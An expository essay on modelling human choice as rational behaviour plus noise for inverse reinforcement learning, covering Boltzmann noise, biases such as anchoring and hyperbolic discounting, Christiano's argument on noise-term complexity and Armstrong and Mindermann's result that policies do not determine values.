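# Can human behaviour be modelled as rational behaviour plus noise?

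## Modelling a person as a rational agent who makes errors

"Rational behaviour plus noise" is a model of human choice in which a person has settled values, generally picks the option that best serves those values, and sometimes makes mistakes. Psychologists and economists built models of this kind to describe how people choose. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted them because they want machines to act on what people value, and those values are hard to write down by hand. If behaviour is values plus error, a program that can remove the error should be left with the values.

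This project is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score for each outcome, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the score. A survey of the field by Arora and Doshi (2018) defines it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify the score by hand. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans report that others, most notably the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have proposed it as a way for AI systems, including ones much more powerful than any person, to learn human values.

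*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who is walking through town looking for somewhere to eat and can go to a vegetarian café or a donut store. Her *policy* specifies what she would do in every situation, whether or not she is hungry or in a hurry, and whether the café is open or shut. Her *reward function* gives each action in each situation a numerical score for how much she values it. Suppose dinner at the café scores 1 more than dinner at the donut store. Her *planner* is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, including the effects of haste, forgetting and temptation.

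An observer sees only what Alice does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write p(R) = π, where a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π. Inverse reinforcement learning infers R from π, which requires an assumption about p. The simplest assumption is that the planner is perfectly rational, but then Alice would go to the café every time. Since she sometimes ends up with a donut, the observer needs a *noise term*, which is whatever we must add to rational behaviour to reproduce actual behaviour, whether random or structured.

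### Copying a person and inferring what they want

A machine could instead imitate Alice. Imitation learning aims only at a policy similar to the human one, so it needs no theory of what she wants. But a copy of Alice goes to the donut store as often as she does, including on the evenings when that is a mistake, so it does only as well as she does by her own values.

The same ceiling applies to a model that copies many people at once. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for generative models, which learn to reproduce the probabilities in their training data. If each person is equally likely to have supplied any given choice, a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the average of their choice probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the expected reward of the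 best person.

An exact copy of Alice cannot do better than she does, but a machine that always takes her most common choice can, as long as that choice is the right one. If she eats at the café on most evenings, the machine goes there every evening. This removes her slips without any model of her values. Zhang and colleagues tried this on chess. They trained models on games between online players rated no higher than 1000, and had the models play almost deterministically, taking the most likely move. The models reached a rating of about 1500. Training on players rated up to 1300 also gave about 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues connect with a lack of diversity in the data.

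Armstrong and Mindermann mention that the reward function is also useful for machines that must work in new environments and for machines whose aims people need to be able to interpret. If a noodle shop opens next to the café, a record of Alice's past visits contains no visit to the new shop for a machine to copy, but a reward function that scores price, distance and the absence of meat can be applied to it immediately. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point using cars. They argue that it would be hard to derive a policy for a self-driving car from the habits of human drivers in the 1930s, though the two tasks are similar.

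However, inferring a reward function does not by itself let a machine outperform its demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that the usual methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is nearly optimal. If Alice mostly eats donuts, such a method infers that she likes them. Brown and colleagues outperformed their demonstrators by adding a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. On Atari games and simulated walking robots, machines trained on the resulting reward function often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

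A theorem in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives sufficient conditions for a machine to outperform its demonstrator when reward is a weighted sum of known features. Roughly, the demonstrator must fall far enough short of the optimum, the learned reward must be close enough to the true one, and the machine's behaviour must be close to optimal under the true reward. The guarantee then depends on how close the learned reward is, and for an observer who has only Alice's choices and no ranking of them, that depends on knowing which choices to discount.

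### The Boltzmann formula

Most work in the field answers that question with *Boltzmann noise*, also called softmax noise or noisy rationality. The probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a))

Here V(a) is the value of option a, including both its immediate reward and the rewards it leads to later, and β measures how reliable the chooser is. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a psychological study of how people guess each other's goals, uses a high β for little noise and a low β for a lot. At β = 0 Alice chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the better option approaches 1.

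With two options the formula reduces to something easy to compute. Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(café) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δ))

where Δ is the value of the café minus the value of the donut store. Alice's Δ is 1. If β = 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), and she goes to the café on 73% of evenings. If β = 3, it is 1 / (1 + 0.05), or 95%.

The size of the stake matters as much as β does. If β stays at 1 and the café is better by 5, she chooses it more than 99% of the time. The formula therefore implies that people make large mistakes far less often than small ones.

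An observer has to infer β and Δ from Alice's choices. Suppose she goes to the café on 73% of evenings. Solving the formula gives only the product, β · Δ = 1. The café may be better by 1, with β = 1. It may be better by 10, with β = 0.1, in which case Alice cares a great deal about dinner but chooses very carelessly. Or it may be better by 0.1, with β = 10, in which case she barely cares but chooses carefully. All of these predict the same 73%, so observing another thousand evenings would not distinguish them.

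For some purposes this does no harm. Armstrong and Mindermann note that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the order of the options, so optimal behaviour stays the same. The observer can also compare Alice's own preferences with one another if β stays the same from one choice to the next. If she picks the new noodle shop over the donut store 95% of the time, its reward exceeds the donut store's by three times as much as the café's does. The formula then predicts that she will pick the noodle shop over the café 88% of the time, which the observer can check. But the observer cannot tell from choices alone how much dinner matters to Alice compared with someone else whose β may differ, which would help a machine decide how to divide a good meal between them.

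### Where the approach came from

The formula predates its use in AI. Brown and colleagues trace the version for comparing two options to the preference models associated with Bradley and Terry (1952) and Luce. Psychologists needed such models because people offered the same two options twice do not always make the same choice. Economists call the formula the logit model, and developers now use it to train language models on human preferences.

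Inverse reinforcement learning began with no noise in its model of behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. Many would, including one that gives zero reward for everything, since every choice is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested rules of thumb for choosing among them, favouring reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

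Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) added noise in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a probability distribution over whole plans that matches the observed behaviour on measured features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and is otherwise as spread out as possible. The solution is the Boltzmann formula applied to plans. Plans with equal rewards are equally likely, and plans with higher rewards are "exponentially more preferred". Under this model, a long record of Alice choosing the café on 73% of evenings also rules out the all-zero reward, under which she would choose it on half of them.

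Ziebart and colleagues used data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They used a fifth of the usable trips to infer the drivers' shared preferences about roads and turns, without asking the drivers to state them. They then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. The predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance on average, a modest gain over the 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

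Even if the noise is purely random, a modeller has to decide where it enters the choice. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch while the third is separate. If the noise applies to whole routes, drivers take each one a third of the time. If it applies at each junction, they take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. An observer who assumed the noise applied to whole routes, when it actually applied at each junction, would wrongly infer that drivers prefer the separate route.

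### Random noise and bias

Boltzmann noise is an example of *random noise*, error with no pattern beyond its size. It averages out over many choices. With Δ = 1 and β = 1, Alice's share of café evenings will typically differ from 73% by about 14 percentage points over ten evenings, so a short record can mislead. Over a thousand evenings it will typically differ by 1.4 points, which is too little to make her look like someone who prefers donuts.

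A *bias* is error with a pattern. For example, the smell of frying might add 2 to the pull of the donut store whenever Alice stands near it, although on reflection she thinks it adds nothing to the worth of her dinner. The donut store then leads by 1 when she chooses, and she eats at the café on only 27% of evenings. An observer using the Boltzmann formula will suspect after ten evenings that she prefers donuts, and will be sure of it after a thousand. By then the observer will have a precise estimate that she prefers the donut store by 1, when on reflection she prefers the café by 1.

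Pooling many people's answers has the same limit. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on statements by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew as little as 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest independently of the others. The model's most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. But they add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote returns the misconception. Likewise, if everyone in town gives in to the smell of frying, the most common choice will be the donut.

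Evans and colleagues give Alice *hyperbolic discounting*, a better-studied bias than the influence of a smell. A person with this bias divides the value of a future outcome by a number that grows with the delay, such as 1 + d for a delay of d steps. Suppose the café is worth 7 and the donut store 4, and Alice starts five steps from the café and three from the donut store. The café looks better at first, at 7/6 against 4/4, so she sets off for it. Her route passes the donut store. At its door the donut is worth the full 4, while the café, still two steps away, has a discounted value of 7/3, so she goes in, which she had not foreseen. None of this is random, and she will do the same thing on the same route tomorrow.

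An observer's conclusions about a person's preferences depend on which errors the observer's model allows. Evans and colleagues considered a person who, on three outings, chose the donut store twice and the café once. Using a model that allowed only for random noise, they inferred that the person preferred donuts and had visited the café by chance. When they also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the same choices gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. This is a weak conclusion from three observations, but the probability rose as they lowered the prior probability of heavy random noise.

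They also mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose that, by his own values, smoking on a given day is 1 unit worse than abstaining, and that β = 1. Under Boltzmann noise, the probability that he smokes every day for a month is then less than one in 10¹⁷, so an observer who trusts the formula has to conclude that he wants to smoke. That conclusion would predict his behaviour very well. To avoid it, the observer needs a noise term with the right pattern, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

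## The argument that an accurate noise term is as complex as human thought

Christiano's doubt comes from his post on the "easy goal inference problem". He gives the observer unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers this problem wide open, and thinks it would stay hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

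Such a table covers far more than past behaviour. Alice's table includes what she would do on an evening when the café is shut, and what she would answer if a friend asked her in the morning whether she regretted last night's donut. It already contains anything the observer could learn by interviewing her. Rohin Shah, who introduced the post when it appeared in a series on value learning, notes that the observer's account of what she wants need not be a reward function.

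Christiano grants this because he expects ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict human behaviour fairly well and match expert performance. He wants to know what would still be missing once we had such machines.

One commenter on the post thought that even the complete table would miss a desire that has no connection to anything a person says or does. Every row would be the same without the desire, so an observer could find it only by looking inside the person's brain. Another commenter asked why anyone should count this as a real goal, and how inspecting the brain would reveal it. Such desires would make the problem harder than Christiano supposes, so his argument doesn't depend on whether they exist.

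### Why the error model does the main work

To serve Alice better than she serves herself, a machine has to depart from her table somewhere, and the error model determines which parts of her behaviour the machine keeps and which it throws out. Suppose again that she eats at the café on 73% of evenings. If the error model treats the donut evenings as slips, the machine will always choose the café. If it treats the café evenings as giving in to a health-conscious friend, the machine will always choose the donut store. Both error models can fit her behaviour equally well, yet they lead to opposite choices, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

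The error models in question are very simple. Some add Gaussian noise to the observations of what a person did, and others are versions of Boltzmann noise. Christiano replies that human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely "reproductive success", which doesn't help anyone work out where Alice would like to eat. He also thinks cognitive science is much more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

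He therefore expects the error model to be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. A machine also can't learn the error model in the usual way, by becoming more accurate, because an accurate model of behaviour has to reproduce the mistakes along with everything else.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one point to another, and the Pittsburgh taxi drivers closely match it. He doubts that the same method would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, whose consequences aren't confined to a simple domain.

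### Twenty considerations and time for five

The post says little about why the error model should be so complicated, but Christiano gave a reason in a comment on Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a post about whether AI systems might form the same concepts as people. People often run out of time to think. An accurate noise term has to predict what they won't have time to think about, so it has to specify how they think. He suspected that the noise term would be "exactly as complex as the human brain itself".

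A woman looking for a flat cares about twenty things, including the rent, the commute, the light, the noise and whether the place is damp. A ten-minute viewing gives her time to weigh five of them.

Specifying how many of the twenty considerations she weighs takes a little over 4 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The modeller has to do this only once. Specifying which five she weighs takes about 14 bits, because there are 15,504 ways to choose five considerations from twenty. If the set changes unpredictably from one flat to the next, specifying it for a hundred viewings takes about 1,400 bits.

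A modeller could avoid this complexity by assuming that she weighs five considerations chosen at random. This noise term is short, but it can mislead badly. It gives damp a one in four chance of coming to mind at each viewing, so the probability that it never does in thirty viewings is about 1 in 5,600. If in fact she never thinks of damp, an observer who trusts the model will see that it made no difference to thirty decisions and conclude that she doesn't mind it.

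The considerations she actually thinks of have causes. She listens for traffic because her last flat was above a bus stop. She checks the rent first because the listings site shows it first. A stain on the ceiling would remind her of damp, but the landlord has painted over it. A noise term that predicts her five considerations must include a model of her memories, her habits and what catches her eye.

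These patterns can also shorten the noise term. If she weighed the same five things at every flat, 14 bits would cover all her viewings. So the argument holds only if what she considers varies from flat to flat, in ways that depend on much of the rest of her mind. That seems plausible, since what people think of in an unfamiliar kitchen can depend on almost anything that has happened to them.

Predicting her thoughts takes all 14 bits, but predicting her decision takes fewer. If the observer sees only whether she takes the flat, there is at most 1 bit to predict per viewing. But her complete policy also includes the questions she asks the letting agent, the cupboards she opens, and what she would reply if asked what she was thinking about. An accurate model of all this has to get the five considerations right.

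### Being reminded and being swayed

She and a man who truly doesn't care about damp would both take a cheap, damp flat if nobody mentioned the damp. If a friend asks about it, she turns the flat down and he still takes it. A complete policy covers both situations, so it distinguishes the two people, even if a record of ordinary viewings doesn't.

We can't tell from her policy alone whether her answer after the reminder shows what she values and her answer without it was a mistake. Suppose the friend mentions instead that the previous tenant died in the flat. She turns it down again, although in a calmer moment she thinks that a death there makes no difference to how good a home it is. Her policy has the same form in both cases. She takes the flat if her friend says nothing and refuses it if her friend speaks. We would say that the friend informed her by mentioning the damp and swayed her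 by mentioning the death, but the policy doesn't contain that distinction.

The observer could check what the person would say a week later. That might well be sensible, but it means trusting her later judgement over her earlier one, and the observer needs a reason to treat reflection as a source of her values.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, a post on the Alignment Forum, has a similar example about a person bidding for chocolate. A nicer description of the chocolate may bias the person's bid, or it may make the person enjoy the chocolate more, in which case the higher bid is not a mistake. The post lists six combinations of biases and rewards that all produce the same policy, and points out that identifying the genuine one takes further information. Picking one of six takes about 2.6 bits, none of which can come from the policy, since it is the same for all six.

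### A lower bound on the noise term

Kolmogorov complexity can make the claim about complexity more exact. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same measure for their theorem on decompositions. Here K(π) is the complexity of the person's policy, K(R, p\*) is the complexity of her reward function R together with a perfectly rational planner p\*, and K(N) is the complexity of the noise term N.

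Suppose that R, p\* and N together reproduce the policy exactly. Then one way to write a program for the policy is to join the shortest program for R and p\* to the shortest program for N, and add a few instructions for combining them. The shortest program for the policy cannot be longer than this one, so

K(π) ≤ K(R, p\*) + K(N) + c

where c covers the instructions for combining the parts and is small compared with the rest. Rearranging gives

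K(N) ≥ K(π) − K(R, p\*) − c

The noise term must therefore be at least as complex as the policy, minus the complexity of the values and the rational planner. If the policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the values and planner together take 50,000, the noise term needs at least about 950,000 bits.

The shortest noise term that works also takes no more than about K(π) bits, because a noise term can output the policy directly, whatever the rational planner's output is. Its length is therefore between K(π) − K(R, p\*) and K(π), give or take a small amount. If the values and the planner are simple, these limits are close together, and the noise term is nearly as complex as all of the person's behaviour.

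This supports a weaker claim than Christiano's remark about the brain. Many features of a brain, such as the exact course of its small blood vessels, don't affect the person's behaviour, and the noise term can leave them out. A full simulation of the brain would produce the policy, but much shorter programs may also produce it.

The rational planner probably adds little to K(R, p\*), because "try every plan and keep the one with the highest score" is a short program. It would take an extremely long time to run, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time, and Christiano assumes unlimited computing power anyway.

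A full description of the flat-hunter's values could be long. Twenty fixed weights would take only a few hundred bits, but damp may matter more to her if she has a baby, light may matter less if she works nights, and the description would also have to cover friendship and justice. If her values take 600,000 of the 1,000,000 bits, the noise term must take at least 400,000. If they take all of them, the argument sets no minimum for the noise term. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that modelling all human mistakes was about as hard as modelling all human values, and called inverse reinforcement learning "a reshuffling of complexity". On that view the noise term is still enormous, but it needn't account for most of the total.

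The noise term also has to cover ignorance. If the flat-hunter speaks Finnish and has never heard that the street floods, both facts affect her policy, but neither is a bias. A modeller could put her beliefs in a separate component. The bound would then apply to her beliefs and errors combined, and the part consisting of errors could be much smaller.

There is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can check these figures for a real person. The bound shows what follows if human behaviour is much more complex than human values, and the argument that it is relies on examples like the viewings.

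### Treating the person as a bounded reasoner

A commenter on the post suggested a simpler way to account for limited thought. The machine could model a person as a good reasoner with limited computing resources and unknown goals. He proposed AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that searches programs of limited length and running time for the best way to act.

In his example, a person is free to shoot her own foot and declines, so the machine infers that she values her foot. Someone then asks her whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and will shoot her in the foot if she gets it wrong. She gets it wrong. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would have to conclude that she likes being shot in the foot when people ask her maths questions, whereas one that assumed she had limited computing power would conclude that the question was too hard for her.

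A limit on computing steps improves on perfect rationality without needing a catalogue of human errors. It explains why anybody would fail to compute a distant digit of pi in the time available, because the number of steps required is large and easy to measure. But it doesn't explain why the flat-hunter never thinks of damp, which takes no time once something brings it to mind.

The assumption can even make the machine's inferences less accurate. A good reasoner who could weigh only five considerations would choose the five that matter most. If the machine assumes that the flat-hunter does this, and she never considers damp, it will infer that damp ranks low among her concerns.

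The commenter conceded that AIXI-tl probably makes different mistakes from people. In a more formal version of his proposal, the machine starts with a prior (an initial set of probabilities) over possible goals and bounded reasoners, and updates it as it observes the person. He admitted that much of the "magic" lay in choosing the prior. Christiano agreed and said that removing this magic was the open problem. A prior that gave high probability to the right combination of memory, salience and habit would solve the flat-hunter's case, but whoever wrote it would already need to know how people fail to think of things.

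### More time to think, or fewer errors to model

Another commenter agreed that modelling every human mistake is hopeless, but argued that the machine doesn't have to. People could receive more and more information about the outcomes of their actions and more time to deliberate, including time to decide what information to look at. The machine would observe how their choices change and infer what they would choose with unlimited information and time.

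This has obvious appeal in the flat-hunter's case. With a free afternoon and a surveyor's report, she can weigh all twenty considerations, so nobody has to predict which five she would have managed in ten minutes. But the report is also a reminder, as is a newspaper cutting about the previous tenant's death, and somebody still has to decide which of them she should see. If she decides for herself, her choice may depend on what she happens to read first. No experiment can observe the further step from an afternoon to unlimited time.

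The commenter was unsure whether the result would count as a reasonable representation of what a person wants, but thought it might make solving Christiano's simplified problem unnecessary. Christiano prefers a similar approach. He is pessimistic about inferring hidden values and would rather use the human policy to guide a process of deliberation, and let that process define what is valuable. This approach avoids the need for a noise term, but doesn't refute his claim about it.

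The same commenter also proposed modelling only the errors relevant to catastrophic actions, especially actions that would let an AI system take power away from people. He thought a fairly simple description of a few human limitations might remove most of the danger, even if the system still could not determine whether a person would want a new city to be more like New York or Jakarta.

The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a noise term that reproduces the whole policy, and a model of a small part of someone's behaviour can be much simpler. People also agree about catastrophes far more than they agree about cities. The drawback is that the machine is no longer guaranteed to improve on people's judgement in everything else, which was a large part of the reason for inferring values.

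It may also be hard to say in advance which errors matter. A commenter under Sotala's post was most worried about cases unlike anything in the training data, such as outcomes that only advanced nanotechnology could produce, or ways of manipulating people that human brains cannot conceive of. The flat-hunter would recognise the importance of damp as soon as somebody mentioned it. But if people cannot understand a consideration when they hear it, their behaviour gives the machine very little evidence, and some catastrophic actions may involve such considerations. A short list of known limitations would help most with dangers that people can already describe.

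### Whether an approximation is enough

Christiano and a commenter called Jacob Cannell had the longest argument about the noise term, in the comments under Sotala's post. Cannell wanted to build a large model of human behaviour, find the component that best explains people's actions, and use that component as the machine's goal. He guessed that a few hundred lines of code would be enough to set up the problem, given unlimited computing power and perfect data.

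Christiano answered that the component labelled "utility function" would not necessarily contain what people value, and might hold only a useful heuristic for explaining a small part of their behaviour. Cannell replied that even if people didn't fit the framework, the search would find the best approximation within it, "which is probably good enough".

Whether an approximate model is good enough depends on whether it approximates a person's values or only her choices. Suppose damp flats rent for £100 a month less than dry ones, but the flat-hunter, when she thinks about it, would want £300 off to put up with damp. As long as nobody reminds her about damp, a model that gives it no weight predicts her choices perfectly. If a machine then uses that model to search ten thousand listings for her, it will favour damp flats because they look like bargains. Renting one would leave her £200 a month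 worse off, by her own reckoning, than renting a similar dry flat. A model that is wrong by £10 about how much she would pay for a balcony can cost her at most £10 a month. Her loss depends on how far the inferred values are from her own, and they can be far off even when the model predicts her choices well.

Cannell proposed judging the method by whether the machine does what people want better than the experts it learned from. He suggested testing this on Atari games, by inferring the score from records of expert play and training a machine to maximise it. Christiano agreed that this would probably beat imitation. But he thought that most or all of the published methods, given unlimited data and a detailed enough description of each situation, would end up reproducing the experts' most common move. To do better, the learner would have to give the data little weight and rely on a preference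 for simple reward functions. That can work for Atari, where the true reward is a number on the screen. Brown and colleagues later succeeded on Atari, but they relied instead on a ranking of the demonstrations.

As the exchange went on, Cannell partly came to agree with Christiano. When he wrote out his model in four lines of mathematics, he saw that it could set the reward to 1 everywhere and put all the detail into its world model. He then proposed making the world model no larger than the human cortex and training it first on situations in which nobody acts, so that it learned about the world before it learned about choices. The size limit would also be a first step towards modelling limited rationality. But like the number five, it restricts how much a person can think about without indicating what she thinks about. Cannell expected later versions to need increasingly detailed models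 of the brain, and he concluded that the approach, "if taken all the way", seems to require reverse engineering the brain. He still thought inverse reinforcement learning the most promising route to learning values.

The complexity of the noise term alone need not make the project fail. Engineers routinely train models too complicated for anyone to write by hand, and Christiano expects machines to become good at predicting people. With enough data, a machine might learn to predict which five considerations the flat-hunter will weigh at each viewing. But even if it could then predict that she will overlook the damp in the next flat, it would still need some basis for treating this as a mistake.

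## Why accuracy and simplicity do not pick out the values

Scientists usually choose among models of the same data by keeping those that fit best and preferring the simplest of them. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on decompositions with Sören Mindermann, argues that this rule cannot separate the flat-hunter's values from her errors. It would give an observer a reason to call overlooking damp a mistake if the simplest accurate model of her had one part for values and another for errors, and overlooking damp fell in the part for errors. Armstrong's easiest example concerns the price of a keyboard.

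### A keyboard and an irrelevant number

In one experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they asked how much the students would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, although the digits had nothing to do with the product. Psychologists call this bias *anchoring*.

Armstrong's imaginary buyer values a cordless keyboard at $25. If nobody mentions a number, he offers $25 plus random noise with a standard deviation of $5. If he first hears a number s, he offers

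offer = ¾ · 25 + ¼ · s + noise

After hearing 20 he offers $23.75 on average, and after hearing 80 he offers $38.75. Any account of his offers must include some random noise, because he makes different offers after hearing the same number.

An observer could explain his offers in three ways. On the *random-noise account*, the keyboard is worth $25 to him and his errors are random. On the *anchoring account*, it is worth $25 to him, but hearing a number s pulls his offer a quarter of the way towards s, and his offer also has random noise. On the *odd-values account*, his only errors are random, and the keyboard is worth ¾ · 25 + ¼ · s dollars to him once he has heard s.

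The random-noise account is the shortest because it needs no rule about the number, but it predicts his offers badly. Statisticians can weigh length against fit by measuring both in bits. They add the length of the model to the length of the data when encoded using the model. The less probable an offer is under the model, the more bits it takes to record.

Suppose s is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The buyer's average offer after hearing s differs from $25 by s/4 − 6.25, and the mean square of this difference is about 89.6. With a noise variance of 25, the random-noise account needs 89.6 / (2 · 25 · ln 2), or about 2.6, more bits per offer than the other two. If the observer fits the random-noise account's spread to the data, the standard deviation rises to $10.70 and the excess falls to log₂(10.7 / 5), or 1.1 bits. If a rule about the number adds 100 bits to a model,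 it saves that many bits after about 39 offers, or about 91 with the wider spread. These figures are calculated from Armstrong's set-up; he gives none in bits.

So accuracy soon rules out the random-noise account. But the anchoring account and the odd-values account give the same probability to every offer after every number, so no further offer can favour one over the other. Simplicity doesn't separate them either. Both contain the rule with ¾ and ¼, which is about equally long whether it is in the planner, as in the anchoring account, or in the reward function, as in the odd-values account.

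A machine sent to get the keyboard for the buyer would behave very differently under the two accounts. Under the anchoring account, it should never pay more than $25. Under the odd-values account, it should pay up to $38.75 if the buyer has just heard the number 80, and it could make the keyboard worth $43.50 to him by saying "ninety-nine" as he opens the box.

An observer could break the tie by penalising complexity in the reward function more heavily than complexity in the planner. This gives the right answer for the keyboard. Armstrong objects that some human preferences are complicated, such as those about cooking and music. Under this rule, a person's taste for sour food at breakfast and sweet food at night might be classified as a bias.

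The exact tie depends on the observer having written down exactly the right rule, which nobody can do for a real person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how preferences lead to behaviour will be free of error. So in practice, one account might fit slightly better than the other. But a modeller could remove that advantage by moving the rule that produced it from the planner to the reward function, or the other way round.

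### What a preference for simplicity is good for

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) review why scientists prefer simple models. The standard formulas for choosing between models reward fit and penalise complexity. Dubova and colleagues note that the main goal of these formulas is arguably accurate prediction, and that the preference for simplicity is a by-product. A very flexible model can fit the noise in its training data and then predict new data badly, and the penalty guards against this.

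Simplicity is a fallible guide even to prediction. A model that is too simple can miss real structure, and Dubova and colleagues describe cases in which models with far more parameters than data points predict well. Choosing between the two remaining accounts of the keyboard buyer on grounds of simplicity would not improve prediction, because both make the same predictions.

They also distinguish two senses in which a model can be simple. It may allow few patterns in the data, or it may have few meaningful parts. The anchoring account and the odd-values account are equally simple in both senses, because they allow the same offers and each consists of a price, a rule about the number and some noise.

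Their review also warns against treating the parts of a model as parts of the world. In one demonstration, the estimated effect of a Lego box's minimum age on its price was positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model included variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. A Lego researcher can at least weigh the pieces to get more data, but someone observing the keyboard buyer may already know every offer he would ever make, which would leave no further offers to learn about.

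### Any reward function fits any policy

The keyboard might be an unrepresentative case, but Armstrong has an even simpler example. A machine can press button A or button B, and a person can press button X. The machine's whole program is to start by pressing A repeatedly, switch between A and B each time the person presses X, and shut down after a large number of turns.

The machine may want to press A, in which case X overrides its wishes, much as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press B, in which case X frees it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or it may want to press whichever button it is currently pressing, in which case it is always fully rational and X changes its tastes. All three interpretations fit everything the machine does, even for an observer who has its full program.

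One unconvinced reader asked why these three reward functions were more natural than others, such as the total number of presses, but adding candidates only makes the observer's task harder. Another thought biology would settle the question, since we could say that X had damaged the machine if an odd number of presses of X reduced its evolutionary fitness. That may be a sensible way to decide, but it relies on the premise that lost fitness means damage, which we don't get from watching the buttons.

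Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result in one line. For any policy π, there is a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every reward function R. Even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function. They compare this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

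The same gap appears if the observer reasons with probabilities. To judge how well R explains the policy, the observer has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. This requires P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour, and the policy doesn't supply it.

Earlier work had found other kinds of ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward function, such as the all-zero one that Ng and Russell had to deal with. An observer can resolve much of this ambiguity by watching a rational agent in many different environments. This may not help if the agent's rationality is unknown, because the planner that ignores its input can be defined to produce the observed behaviour in every environment.

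Knowing the right kind of planner removes this freedom, but behaviour may still not determine the values. Hyperbolic discounting, which led Alice into the donut store, is one example. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts the future. They conclude that the behaviour of agents with non-exponential discounting, including hyperbolic discounters, generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy for it. Evans and colleagues did draw a conclusion about a hyperbolic discounter from three outings, but they considered only a small family of reward functions and assigned them prior probabilities.

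### Three decompositions that are almost as simple as possible

Results like the one-line theorem are common in the study of learning, where they are known as "no free lunch" theorems. They rarely cause problems in practice, because a mild preference for simple hypotheses is usually enough to avoid them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference isn't enough here. They argue this using three degenerate decompositions that can be constructed from any policy, including Alice's.

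In the first, written (p_π, 0), Alice values nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner is a fixed routine that outputs her policy. A machine serving these values would have no reason to choose one action over another.

In (p_g, R_π), Alice values being exactly as she is. R_π gives 1 to whatever action her policy specifies in each situation and 0 to every other action. Her planner p_g is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward:

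p_g(R)(s) = argmaxₐ R(s, a)

Maximising R_π reproduces her policy, because only the action she takes scores 1. A machine that maximised it would make the same choices she does, including her choices about donuts.

The last is (−p_g, −R_π), in which Alice loses 1 for the action she takes and would lose nothing for any other. Her planner always picks the action with the lowest score. A machine maximising −R_π would always choose a different action from the one Alice would take.

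All three look absurd, but they are short. Any decomposition already contains the policy, since a program can recover it by applying the planner to the reward function. If that takes a extra bits, then

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

for every decomposition (p, R) of the policy. In the other direction, it takes only a few instructions to turn the policy into a routine that ignores its input and to add a reward function of zero. If that takes b bits, then

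K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

So the routine is at most a + b bits longer than the simplest decomposition. Suppose again that Alice's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and that a and b are 100 each. Then no decomposition can take fewer than 999,900 bits, and the routine takes at most 1,000,100. The same argument works for the other two, because R_π is easy to write once we have the policy, and a greedy planner is little more than a loop that compares scores.

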